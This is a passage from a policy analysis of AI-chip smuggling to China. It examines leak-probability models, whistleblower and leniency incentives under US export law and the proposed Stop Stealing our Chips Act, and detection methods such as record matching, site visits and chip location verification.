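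Under the same model, a small smuggling ring would be very unlikely to leak. Ten people would have a 0.7 per cent chance of a leak over three years at the FBI rate and about 0.01 per cent at the PRISM rate. Even at the FBI rate, 42 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 per cent risk of a leak. Every case in the table with a count involved fewer than 42 people.

These results need a lot of caution because Grimes deliberately overestimated N, which makes his rates lower bounds, as he acknowledges. The 30,000 for PRISM is the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme, and the 6,700 for Tuskegee is a modern figure for the whole public health service. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the rate per person would be a hundred times higher.

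The overcount probably explains only part of the gap with the earlier example. A 5 per cent chance over three years is about 1.7 per cent per year. PRISM would imply that rate only if about seven people had known of it, far too few for a programme of its size. So either smugglers talk much more readily than civil servants, or the 5 per cent guess is too high.

A smuggler may be more or less likely to report a scheme than an official is to expose a secret program. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, objected to what his employer was doing. A smuggler who resells servers for profit has usually chosen the business, so he is less likely to object to it. But he may have quarrels over money that a salaried official doesn't, and he risks prison if a partner reports him first.

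Grimes also assumes that one leak is enough to end a conspiracy. His FBI example casts doubt on this. Between 1992 and 1997, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI's forensic work, and they ignored him. An early disclosure may also achieve little in smuggling. Lui's alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official where the 27 servers had gone, but the payments to Earthmade continued for months afterward.

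The number of people who know can also change, although the model's simplest version keeps N constant. A broker who leaves a smuggling ring, as some allegedly did in the Supermicro case, still remembers what he saw.

Grimes took all three rates from secrets that had come out, which he acknowledged might make p too high, but he thought his other cautious choices outweighed this problem. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) later expanded the model, but again for a supposed mass conspiracy. His observation that real conspiracies probably stay secret by involving few people, rather than unusually loyal ones, may be more useful for chip smuggling.

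### The schemes nobody caught

The table has the same defect as the three secrets, because it includes only schemes that came to light. Suppose half of all smuggling schemes have three knowing participants and half have twenty. If each participant had a 5 per cent chance of reporting, investigators would hear of 14 per cent of the small schemes and 64 per cent of the large ones. Large schemes would then make up about 82 per cent of known schemes, and the average known scheme would have about 17 knowing participants, compared with 11.5 across all schemes.

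If insiders expose most schemes, the networks that remain hidden are probably smaller than those in the table. If officials mostly find schemes through shipping records or customs checks, the known cases are skewed towards large or careless shipments, regardless of how many people sent them. Prosecutors may also prefer cases with large sums and clear messages, which would also leave out small traders.

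The Washington non-profit C4ADS (2026) searched public records rather than court files and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is slightly less than the price of one Earthmade server. A firm of two or three people could easily handle a shipment of that size.

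C4ADS also found Chinese procurement records showing that between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each, through companies without credentials. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named and thinks its totals are almost certainly too low. Traders whose public records were vaguer would therefore be missing from this sample too.

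Journalists have reached some of the missing people. The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (2024) found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips, and contacted 25 of them. A Singapore broker known as "Brother Jiang" said he found chips and servers through contacts at distributors and system integrators, then helped with shipping and customs papers. He said, "We don't do big orders. That would be too conspicuous."

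One of his deliveries was just six chips, which a 26-year-old Chinese student in Singapore took home in his luggage at the request of someone he knew from college. The student received $100 for each chip. The broker, the acquaintance, the student and a buyer may have been the only four people who knew about it. There was no warehouse to inspect and perhaps no freight forwarder to question.

The trade also included much larger deals. Swanson and Fu interviewed vendors at an electronics market in Shenzhen for *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, a New York Times investigation from August 2024. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another business owner described a shipment of servers with more than 2,000 Nvidia chips from Hong Kong to mainland China. He showed photographs and a message in which he and his supplier arranged the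 delivery for $103 million.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported on the trade, drawing on contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of it. The newspaper estimated that smugglers had brought $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) says that several Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May to companies that supply data centres. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for nearly $400 million, according to Epoch AI.

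Some of those chips may have come from networks that prosecutors later exposed, so a dealer in China could be part of a network already in the table. Epoch AI notes that the Financial Times often mentioned Supermicro servers, and that nobody knows how much of the billion dollars in chips the newspaper reported overlaps with the Supermicro indictment. Prosecutors in that case allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China in April and May 2025, just as the distributors' sales rose sharply.

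Reporters also see a skewed sample, because they are more likely to meet dealers, who have to advertise, than companies that set up shells to import chips for themselves. Epoch AI guesses that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through intermediaries (range 57 to 96 per cent), partly because every diversion it knew of had used them. But it accepts that purely internal schemes are harder for journalists to discover. Dealers may also exaggerate, and the Wall Street Journal warned that some might not have the chips they advertised.

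Still, with many dealers, even a low leak rate could give investigators a steady supply of leads. If each of 70 dealers had a separate supply network with three knowing participants, and each participant had a 5 per cent chance of reporting, about ten of the networks would produce an inside report, though any one network would be fairly safe. In practice many dealers probably share suppliers, so there are fewer independent networks and fewer chances of a report. Those shared suppliers would be especially valuable to an investigator because each could identify several buyers.

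### Why smugglers talked to reporters

Some smugglers have been willing to talk. A broker, a courier and several dealers discussed illegal exports in interviews with strangers who were going to publish what they heard. There is no public sign that any of them reported a supplier to the US government.

The law where they live is probably part of the reason. A dealer in Shenzhen was not admitting to a crime under Chinese law, and lawyers told The Wall Street Journal that the student had not broken Singapore's law either. An American official would have seen the same conduct as a possible violation of US law.

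Users in China have also been open about their chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, named A100s in the published code for a 2024 model. A related research team reported using eight H100s. These statements suggest that the researchers saw little danger in naming the hardware. They do not prove smuggling, since Chinese companies had stockpiled A100s before the controls and could rent chips abroad.

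Reporters could also let people stay anonymous. "Brother Jiang" is a nickname, and the broker behind the $120 million order called himself William. A source takes very little risk by describing anonymously how the trade works. An investigator would want the names on the invoices, the serial numbers and perhaps testimony in court, and a broker who provided those would lose his suppliers and possibly his freedom to travel.

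Dealers talk about what they can get as an ordinary part of business. A Beijing distributor who tells a stranger that there is "always a way" to obtain chips is saying roughly what he would tell a customer. Publicity might scare off some suppliers, but it might also bring in buyers, whereas a report to BIS could only reduce his supply.

Some may have acted partly out of pride. The student told The Wall Street Journal that he was glad to have done something for his country and made a little extra money, and that he would carry chips again. A larger payment from the American government might not persuade someone who thinks the American rule is wrong.

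Local law cannot explain why smugglers talked in every case, because at least one group of journalists met them inside the United States, where smuggling can bring years in prison. The Online Journalism Awards entry for their documentary, *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, mentions meetings with people on the ground there. Those people may have trusted the journalists to protect them, or thought that nobody in government was paying attention.

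The smugglers chose to reveal prices, delivery times and methods, which help newspaper readers understand the trade but rarely identify a shipment. The dealer with the $103 million delivery revealed the most, since his message came from an exchange with a supplier. The published account does not name that supplier, though an investigator would have needed the name most.

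## What a participant gains and risks by reporting

A participant who reports a scheme to the authorities risks much more than one who talks to a journalist, so he will probably want something in return. Competition authorities have worked on this problem for decades, because price-fixing cartels are also kept secret by the people who profit from them.

### How leniency breaks cartels

Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity from criminal prosecution to the first company that reports a cartel and cooperates, and to its employees who cooperate too. The second company can only bargain for a smaller penalty. About one company a year applied under an older, vaguer policy, and applications rose to about one a month within a few years of the change.

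A cartel member can stay silent if he trusts the others, but if he suspects that a partner is about to call a lawyer, he has to call first, even if he would rather nobody did.

The choice can be written as a condition. For one participant, let:

- B be the profit he still expects from staying silent;
- p be the chance that the authorities catch him if he does;
- F be the penalty if they catch him, with prison converted into money;
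- L be the penalty he still suffers after reporting, which leniency reduces;
- A be the award for reporting, and s the chance that he receives it;
- R be the cost of retaliation, including lost work.

Silence is worth B − pF to him, and reporting is worth sA − L − R. He gains by reporting when:

pF + sA > B + L + R

The chance p depends partly on his partners. If outsiders would expose the scheme with chance d, and each of the other n − 1 participants would report it independently with chance r, then:

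p = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − r)^(n − 1)

Suppose a scheme has five participants and a 10 per cent chance of discovery from outside. If each of the other four has a 5 per cent chance of reporting, then p, the fifth participant's risk of being exposed by someone else, is 27 per cent. If immunity raises each one's chance of reporting to 30 per cent, p rises to 78 per cent, and the fifth has much more reason to report quickly. Fear that others will report can therefore make everyone more likely to report, but participants who all expect silence may stay silent under the same rules.

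Testing this on real cartels is difficult because nobody can count the undetected ones. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller instead inferred the effects of the 1993 leniency policy from changes in the number of cartels discovered. If the policy made cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump at first. If it also discouraged people from forming them, discoveries should then fall below their old level. Twenty years of Justice Department cases fitted both predictions. In Miller's model, leniency raised the detection rate by 62 per cent and cut the rate of cartel formation by 59 per cent. These figures depend on assumptions about undetected cartels, and antitrust fines also rose in those years, which may explain part of the effect.

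European evidence is weaker. In *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program*, published the same year, Steffen Brenner examined 61 cartel cases. Investigations became shorter after the European Union introduced leniency in 1996, but he found no clear sign that cartels had become less stable.

Laboratory experiments let researchers observe every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and three colleagues had pairs of people set prices repeatedly and decide whether to collude. Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed. Leniency deterred more cartels but made those that still formed more stable. Only rewards for reporting led participants to report cartels systematically and lowered prices. An earlier experiment by Jose Apesteguia, Martin Dufwenberg and Reinhard Selten, with groups of three who played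 once, did not find that a bonus for reporting worked better than leniency alone. The participants in these experiments did not risk prison or an angry partner.

The race to confess works less well on smugglers. Cartel members are usually established companies with assets that a regulator can reach, so they all have reason to fear a penalty. A buyer in Shenzhen who never leaves China has little to fear from an American penalty, so his pF is close to zero. American export law also has no equivalent of the single place reserved for the first cartel member to confess.

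### What a company gets for disclosing

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 punishes a wilful violation with up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million. It also lets BIS impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice the value is greater even for a single server at the Earthmade price.

A company can reduce its civil penalty through voluntary self-disclosure, or reporting its own violation before the authorities learn of it. In September 2024, BIS wrote three earlier policy memoranda on self-disclosure into its regulations and changed how it calculates the starting point for a fine, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024). BIS now also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason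 for a heavier penalty, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. BIS had earlier promised to resolve most minor disclosures within 60 days, but that had not noticeably changed how many it received.

In *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?*, Long (2026) compares four BIS penalties. GlobalFoundries and Teledyne FLIR, which disclosed, received penalties of $500,000 and $1 million, while Applied Materials and Seagate, which did not, received penalties of $252.5 million and $300 million. Long notes that the conduct differed in severity, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap disclosure explains. BIS may also be less lenient in chip cases. Troutman Pepper Locke reads the bureau's settlement with Exyte as confirmation that, in cases involving semiconductors or a party on the Entity List, it will fine even a company that discloses.

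If a tip about someone else leads to enforcement, BIS will also count it in the informant's favour in any later case against them, even over unrelated conduct, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations, Their Own and Others*. The regulations now class such a tip as "exceptional cooperation" (the same firm's *Export Regulations Revised to Encourage Self-Disclosures*).

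This credit is useful only to a participant that later gets into trouble. A large freight forwarder with thousands of shipments a week might want it, but a front company that expects to close within a year has no use for it.

Disclosure to BIS addresses only civil liability. A company that tells BIS but not the Justice Department gets no credit in a criminal case, according to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ National Security Division Issues Guidance on Voluntary Self-Disclosures*. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy for nearly all corporate crime. It will decline to prosecute a company that discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, if there are no aggravating circumstances.

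It is doubtful that a chip smuggler could meet the last condition. *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026) points out that the policy does not explain how prosecutors will judge the seriousness of an offence, and that the department's National Security Division has long regarded export crimes as unusually serious. The division's 2024 policy offered most disclosing companies a non-prosecution agreement, which is less generous than declining the case outright.

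The division reached only four public resolutions under its various policies in about ten years. Two involved organisations deceived by their own employees, the biochemical company MilliporeSigma and a space research non-profit, and neither made an unlawful gain. A server maker whose managers secretly supplied China might also claim to be a victim, but it would have earned revenue from the sales, and the security stakes would be much higher. Fagell and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to report until they see the division spare an ordinary profit-making exporter, but the division can't do that until such an exporter comes forward.

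### What an individual gets for cooperating

The Justice Department's policy covers companies, so an employee or trader who took part has to negotiate his own deal, usually through a lawyer. If he comes forward before an investigation begins, prosecutors may agree not to charge him, but they don't have to.

If agents reach a participant before he reports, he can still plead guilty and give evidence. Prosecutors can then choose to ask for a lower sentence for "substantial assistance" under section 5K1.1 of the federal Sentencing Guidelines, and the judge decides how much to take off. A foreigner can cooperate too, but he normally has to put himself within reach of an American court.

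No rule reserves this treatment for the first person to talk, but prosecutors need their first witness more than their fifth, and the last to cooperate may have nothing new to offer. Each member of a ring of three therefore has reason to worry that the other two will talk first. In the known cases, however, any such worry has been visible only after arrest or during an investigation, as with Sun's plea in New York and Lu's confession in Taiwan.

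### The Treasury awards and their gap

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) runs the award programme that comes closest to covering chip smuggling. It covers violations of money-laundering controls, sanctions and a few national security rules. It does not cover violations of the Commerce Department's export controls (Debevoise, *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering*, 2026).

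An informant might earn something from an export case indirectly. Under FinCEN's proposed rule, *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), an award can include fines from another agency's case if the same information led to it. But the Treasury or the Justice Department must first win more than $1 million under one of the laws the programme covers. This could happen if a smuggler sold servers to a buyer under Treasury sanctions. A money laundering charge would not be enough by itself, because the programme covers the Bank Secrecy Act, while the laundering offence is in the criminal code.

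The terms are instructive even for informants who fall outside the programme:

- The award is between 10 and 30 per cent of the money that the government collects, and property it confiscates does not count.
- Foreigners qualify, apart from certain officials. Companies do not.
- A person convicted of a crime related to the case gets nothing.
- An informant who took part but has no conviction may get a smaller award. FinCEN would ignore any fine on a company for conduct that he himself planned.
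- The information must be new to the Treasury and the Justice Department, though someone who adds significantly to an open investigation can still qualify.

An award would not come with immunity, as Akin's *FinCEN Proposes Rule Implementing Treasury Whistleblower Incentives and Anti-Retaliation Protections* notes. FinCEN accepts tips now but will pay no awards until it completes the rule, which it had not done as of late November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026). The agency receives about 87 submissions a year and expects that number to at least double. It could pass tips about chips to BIS, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

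### The award bill

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would close the gap by giving BIS its own programme, with awards of 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026, but the House must pass it too. In November, lawmakers were trying to add chip legislation to the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) names three measures in the Senate's version, none of them the award bill. If the award bill is still unfinished when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

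The bill's program would be open to foreigners, but not to anyone on the Entity List or two other US restriction lists. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, open an investigation. It would then update the informant every 90 days, leaving out anything that might compromise the case. These deadlines would have mattered in the Megaspeed dispute, but they would not require BIS to finish an investigation by any date or impose a fine. Lawfare notes that the informant could not sue the violator, although some other American whistleblower laws allow this.

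The information must be new to BIS, so the second conspirator to describe the same shipments would probably receive no award. Two people who report together would split an award equally, which gives a worried pair a reason to cooperate rather than race to report first.

The bill does not expressly bar a guilty participant from receiving an award, and his guilt is not among the factors that determine its size. It excludes information obtained by means that violate criminal law. A court might apply that exclusion only to stolen documents, or it might also apply it to what a conspirator knows of the plan, because he learned it by committing a crime. The bill provides no immunity and lets BIS share an informant's identity with federal law enforcement, so a participant who applied for an award could be giving prosecutors the evidence to charge him.

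| Route | Who can use it | Open to a guilty participant? | Open to a foreigner? | Does being first matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS self-disclosure | Companies and individuals that may have broken the rules | Yes | Yes | It must come before the authorities find out |
| BIS credit for reporting others | Companies and individuals | Yes, for use in a later case | Not expressly excluded | The tip must lead to enforcement |
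| Justice Department corporate policy | Companies | Yes, without aggravating circumstances | Yes; Germany's SAP got a deal under an older version | It must be voluntary |
| Individual cooperation | People who face or fear charges | Yes | Yes, within reach of a US court | No formal rule, but early help is worth more |
| FinCEN award | Individuals | Not if convicted; otherwise possibly reduced | Yes, except some officials | New information earns most easily |
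| Stop Stealing our Chips Act, not yet law | Individuals | No express bar | Yes, unless on a restriction list | The information must be new to BIS |

### What a $160 million scheme would pay

Hsu and Hao Global admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of chips. A penalty of twice that value would be $320 million. The total could be higher because BIS can charge more than one violation over the same shipment, but $320 million is a reasonable top figure for an informant to use. If BIS imposed and collected all of it, an award under the bill would be between $32 million and $96 million.

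A small exporter will rarely have $320 million to pay a penalty. Most of its revenue goes to the companies that sold it the chips, and a shell company may have no money left by the time BIS demands payment. The award shrinks in proportion to the amount collected.

| Share of the fine collected | Amount collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $320 million | $32 million | $96 million |
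| A quarter | $80 million | $8 million | $24 million |
| One-twentieth | $16 million | $1.6 million | $4.8 million |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An informant who expects BIS to collect one-twentieth, and who sees an even chance that his report leads to a fine, should value the award at $0.8 million to $2.4 million. He would also have to wait for it, possibly for years. Under the bill, BIS "may" pay an award but does not have to, whereas the law behind the FinCEN programme requires at least 10 per cent for an eligible informant.

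An informant's award also depends on which law prosecutors use. The bill bases awards on fines under the export control statute, but prosecutors often charge under other laws, such as the smuggling statute. The bill mentions forfeiture when it describes the programme's purpose, but its award formula counts only fines. An informant could therefore give decisive help in a case that ends in prison sentences, a smuggling fine and confiscated servers, and still receive nothing.

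So a tip would pay the most if it were against a company that can afford a large penalty. Ten per cent of a fine the size of Seagate's is $30 million. Proof that a front company fooled Dell might earn almost nothing by comparison, even if it stopped more chips from being smuggled.

### Five people with different reasons to talk

The same rules look different to a salaried employee and to the owner of a shell company.

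| Person | What silence protects | What reporting offers now | What the bill would add | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer at a server maker | Salary and career | Possible disclosure credit for the employer | A large award if BIS fines the employer | Dismissal |
| Freight forwarder who asked nothing | A client's fees | Credit in a later BIS case | A small chance of an award | Lost business; questions about what the forwarder knew |
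| Reseller who knew | Profit on future sales | A deal with prosecutors | Possible award, no immunity | Prosecution |
| Front-company owner | The largest share of the profit | A deal with prosecutors | Probably little, since his own firm is the likeliest to be fined | Prison; his partners |
| Broker in China | Commission and contacts | Very little | Possible award if BIS learns his name | Punishment in China |

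**The compliance officer** has committed no crime, so L is zero for him, but he may have to wait to qualify for an award. The bill restricts awards for information that comes from compliance or audit work, though its wording leaves some doubt about whether this covers a company's own staff or only outside firms. Anyone covered can still qualify 120 days after telling a senior lawyer, a chief compliance officer or his own supervisor. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that servers worth $510 million left for China in about three weeks, so an officer who waited 120 days would have reported too late to stop any of them. He could skip the wait if he had good reason to think that the company was obstructing an investigation or that his report was needed to prevent serious financial harm.

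FinCEN's proposed delay is also 120 days, but it starts on the day the employee learned the facts, so he doesn't have to alert a boss who might be involved. Paul, Weiss' *Race to Report* describes the resulting competition between individuals who want awards and companies that want credit for disclosing first.

**The forwarder** takes the least money to persuade. Suppose he earns $50,000 a year from the client and thinks he has a one in twenty chance of a $1.6 million award. That chance is worth $80,000 on average, more than a year's fees. But he probably has only an onward waybill to offer, and if the warning signs were strong, the law may treat him as having known about the smuggling. Before reporting, he would need to be sure that BIS would treat him as a witness.

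For **the reseller**, the penalty for his own part in the scheme is a bigger obstacle than the lost profit. Suppose he expects another $2.5 million in profit (B), and retaliation would cost him $0.5 million (R). If caught, he would face a penalty worth $10 million (F), which cooperation would cut to $6 million (L). With the 27 per cent chance of detection from the earlier example, his expected penalty if he stays silent (pF) is $2.7 million. Reporting would cost him $9 million (B + R + L), so he stays silent. An award worth $0.8 million would raise the benefit of reporting to only $3.5 million, which is still too little to change his decision.

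If he is given immunity, L falls to zero and the costs fall to $3 million, so immunity and the award together are enough for him to report. If immunity also made his partners more likely to talk, raising the chance of detection to 78 per cent, he would report without any award. The amounts are invented, but the example shows why an award programme that leaves participants exposed to prosecution will mostly attract people who did not take part.

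**The front-company owner** knows the most and has the least to gain from an award. BIS could hardly justify paying him a share of a fine on his own company, and the company may have no money to pay the fine. Only a deal with prosecutors can help him, and he has to weigh that against his loyalty to partners who may be relatives or old friends.

**The broker in China** profits from the trade and has almost no fear of detection, since his business is legal where he lives. The award would have to make up for his lost trade and the risk of punishment at home for helping a foreign government. He can report anonymously, but BIS may insist on his name before it pays. A few million dollars might tempt a broker who already planned to emigrate, but it would not be worth it for most.

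### Retaliation

An employee dismissed for reporting could sue in federal court under the bill. If he won, he would get his job back with the same seniority, double his lost pay with interest, and his legal costs. The bill covers reports to his employer or the police as well as to BIS.

The bill would do little to protect many people in the trade from retaliation. It restrains only employers, so it would not help a reseller whose suppliers cut him off or a partner who receives threats. A warehouse worker in Kuala Lumpur could apply for the award, but a Malaysian company with no business in the United States might ignore an American judge's order to reinstate him.

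Secrecy is the better protection there, and the bill forbids Commerce staff to reveal information that would identify an informant. But the exceptions are wide. BIS could share that information with other agencies and with foreign police, and would have to disclose it to a defendant if a public case required that. In a ring of three people, the other two might work out who had talked from the questions investigators asked. The anonymous tipster in Singapore avoided most of these risks but gave up any reward.

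### False tips and paid wrongdoers

BIS's existing credit gives companies a reason to accuse their competitors, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024) shows. A large award would also encourage everyone else to report guesses. A new Singaporean reseller with Chinese customers and a poor website might be a smuggler or just a small business, and a rival would benefit from an investigation either way.

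The bill has some defences against false reports. An informant who wants an award must submit his information under penalty of perjury, and one who knowingly lies loses the protection against dismissal. BIS could also stop taking reports from someone who had sent several that were not credible. Informants are paid only if BIS collects a fine, so a false accusation is unlikely to earn them anything. The time officials spend on honest mistakes is probably the greater burden. An office with a backlog would have to assess every report within 60 days, and BIS would have to pay for the extra work from its existing budget until it collected the first fines from informants' cases.

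Basing the award on the penalty collected also gives an insider a reason to let a scheme grow before reporting it, while more chips reach China. If BIS collected the maximum penalty, each further $10 million in shipments would add between $2 million and $6 million to the award. The bill directs BIS to consider timeliness, which encourages earlier reporting, as does the risk that someone else will report first. In a small ring of loyal partners, that risk may be too low to make anyone report sooner.

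The moral objection to paying participants who report is that someone could earn money by smuggling chips and then earn more by informing on his partners. Defence lawyers would make the same point to a jury, and a paid accomplice is an easy witness to attack. The usual reply is that innocent people rarely have the best evidence. A warehouse worker can describe a relabelled box but usually doesn't have the participants' messages showing why it was relabelled.

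Other programmes can pay participants but treat them less favourably. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which polices American derivatives markets, adopted a rule in September 2026 that presumes the full 30 per cent for most smaller awards. An informant who shares the blame loses the presumption but can still receive something, according to The National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026). FinCEN has proposed a similar presumption, which it could also set aside for such an informant. Neither programme pays anyone convicted of a related crime, so a participant who hopes for an award needs prosecutors to agree not to charge him.

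Congress could also offer immunity to the first knowing participant who reports, and keep awards for people who had no part in the plan. That would answer most of the moral objection, since nobody would profit from both the smuggling and the report. Whether to extend immunity to the organiser is a harder choice. In the experiment by Bigoni and her colleagues, excluding ringleaders from leniency did not lead to more cartels, but it did raise prices. In a smuggling ring of two or three people, the organiser may be the only one who knows both the false buyer and the real one.

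## Finding diverted chips without an informant

In a ring of two or three people, perhaps nobody will ever talk, so officials would need another way to find the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls rely on someone being able to detect diversion through third countries after a sale, but provide no way to do it.

### Matching records

The cheapest method is to compare different firms' documents about the same goods. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, an auditor picks a random sample of exported chips and checks that the licence, purchase order, invoice and end-user statement agree on the parties, quantities and destination. The auditor then compares these with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the warehouse's receiving report. Software could do much of the reading. BIS already has the legal power to review such documents,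 but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

This kind of matching helped build the case against ALX, whose shipments went to forwarders that had never paid for them. BIS also needed sales records from Nvidia when it began looking into Megaspeed. But records are harder to get after the first foreign buyer, because American officials can't simply demand a Malaysian reseller's files. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use document checks mainly to confirm that US companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

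Serial numbers found in China can sometimes be matched to a manufacturer's shipments. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Its reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server maker, said the numbers matched a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

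The numbers were on paper because a Shanghai company had pledged the rack as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan, or about $14 million (Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*). A lender wants to know exactly which machine it can seize, so some people in China have a reason to record their smuggled equipment. Grunewald and Fist did not foresee this. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million worth of AI equipment in such financing, though the total may include machines that were not smuggled.

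The match came about a year after the shipment, and this method works only for equipment that someone has borrowed against. The match also required Gigabyte's sales records, since the Chinese documents didn't show who first bought the rack. Gigabyte says it had the necessary export licences, that the buyer had promised in writing not to resell, and that it doesn't know how the rack reached Shanghai. The buyer is not one of the seven firms that Washington blacklisted that month, so checking its name against US lists would not have stopped the sale. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

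### Visiting the site

An end-use check is an official visit to see whether exported goods are at the location and with the recipient the exporter declared. The inspector gets a list of serial numbers in advance, counts the machines and checks the serial numbers of a random sample against the list.

In 2025, BIS had one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australasia. At two data centres a week, that officer would have needed six weeks to visit the 12 Megaspeed sites that Nvidia checked. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They want BIS to set up a system, which does not yet exist, for accrediting private auditors who could make many of the visits.

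A visit can also fail in ways that more staff would not fix. After the alleged use of dummy servers in the New York case, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and verify the identity of the people showing them around. When switched on, a chip can prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, which a sticker cannot do.

Undeclared sites are harder to detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because it concentrated on individual facilities. An inspector in Johor might likewise find every declared server in its rack without learning of an undeclared warehouse.

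Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake. BIS could also ask owners to send particular chips to the nearest US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, a deadline that a chip already in China would probably miss. Suppose smugglers have removed 2 per cent of the chips sold in a country. If BIS asked for 200 chips at random, four would be missing on average, and the chance that at least one would be missing is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 per cent.

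Nobody has yet used return requests to enforce export controls. To do so, BIS would first need a register of every chip and its owner, and foreign resellers might not cooperate. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

### Repairs and software updates

Chips break, and a manufacturer could learn where one has gone when someone requests a repair. Staff at an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips a year, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. At that rate, the buyer of the 2,400 H100s ordered through a Malaysian broker for $120 million would need about 11 replacements a year.

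A Chinese buyer of diverted chips has little reason to ask Nvidia for help, because Nvidia refuses to support diverted systems, a policy it repeated to Tom's Hardware in *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Nvidia therefore probably misses some clues about where the chips are.

A lack of replacement requests could also be a clue if the order is large. If failures are independent, the chance that 2,400 chips need no replacements in a year is about one in 50,000. With 100 chips it is 64 per cent, so a lack of requests from a small customer means almost nothing. Even a large customer may have its own spares or use a local repair firm, so the manufacturer would have to ask the customer before drawing any conclusion.

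Software update requests are weaker evidence because they may show where an engineer is sitting rather than where the server is. A Chinese company might manage lawfully rented servers in Malaysia from an office in Shanghai, so an update request from Shanghai is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove smuggling.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification relies on the speed of light. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered, and the new number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.

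Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal had at most t/2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the greatest possible distance in kilometres is:

d = 200 × t/2 = 100t

A reply that takes 10 ms therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables bend and equipment along the way adds delay.

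Whether 1,000 km is good enough depends on where the server is. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong would take at least 26 ms to answer a Singapore server, and a 10 ms reply rules that location out. But the southern edge of China's Yunnan province is only about 800 km from Bangkok. A chip that answers a Bangkok server in 10 ms could be on either side of the Chinese border, and the verifier would need a faster reply or a second server to tell which.

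A quick reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one may just mean that the network is busy. A smuggler's chips might also never reply, so officials would need a rule on how long a buyer can leave new chips switched off before someone investigates. A two-month limit would have triggered an investigation of the servers supposedly in Company-1's warehouse before Supermicro's August audit.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Four of the systems in Megaspeed's largest listed order cost more than $12.5 million. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. A capable adversary could distort the timing or take over a landmark server, so Avellar and Grunewald propose putting more servers near risky borders and registering each chip at a particular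 site.

### A chip that needs permission to run

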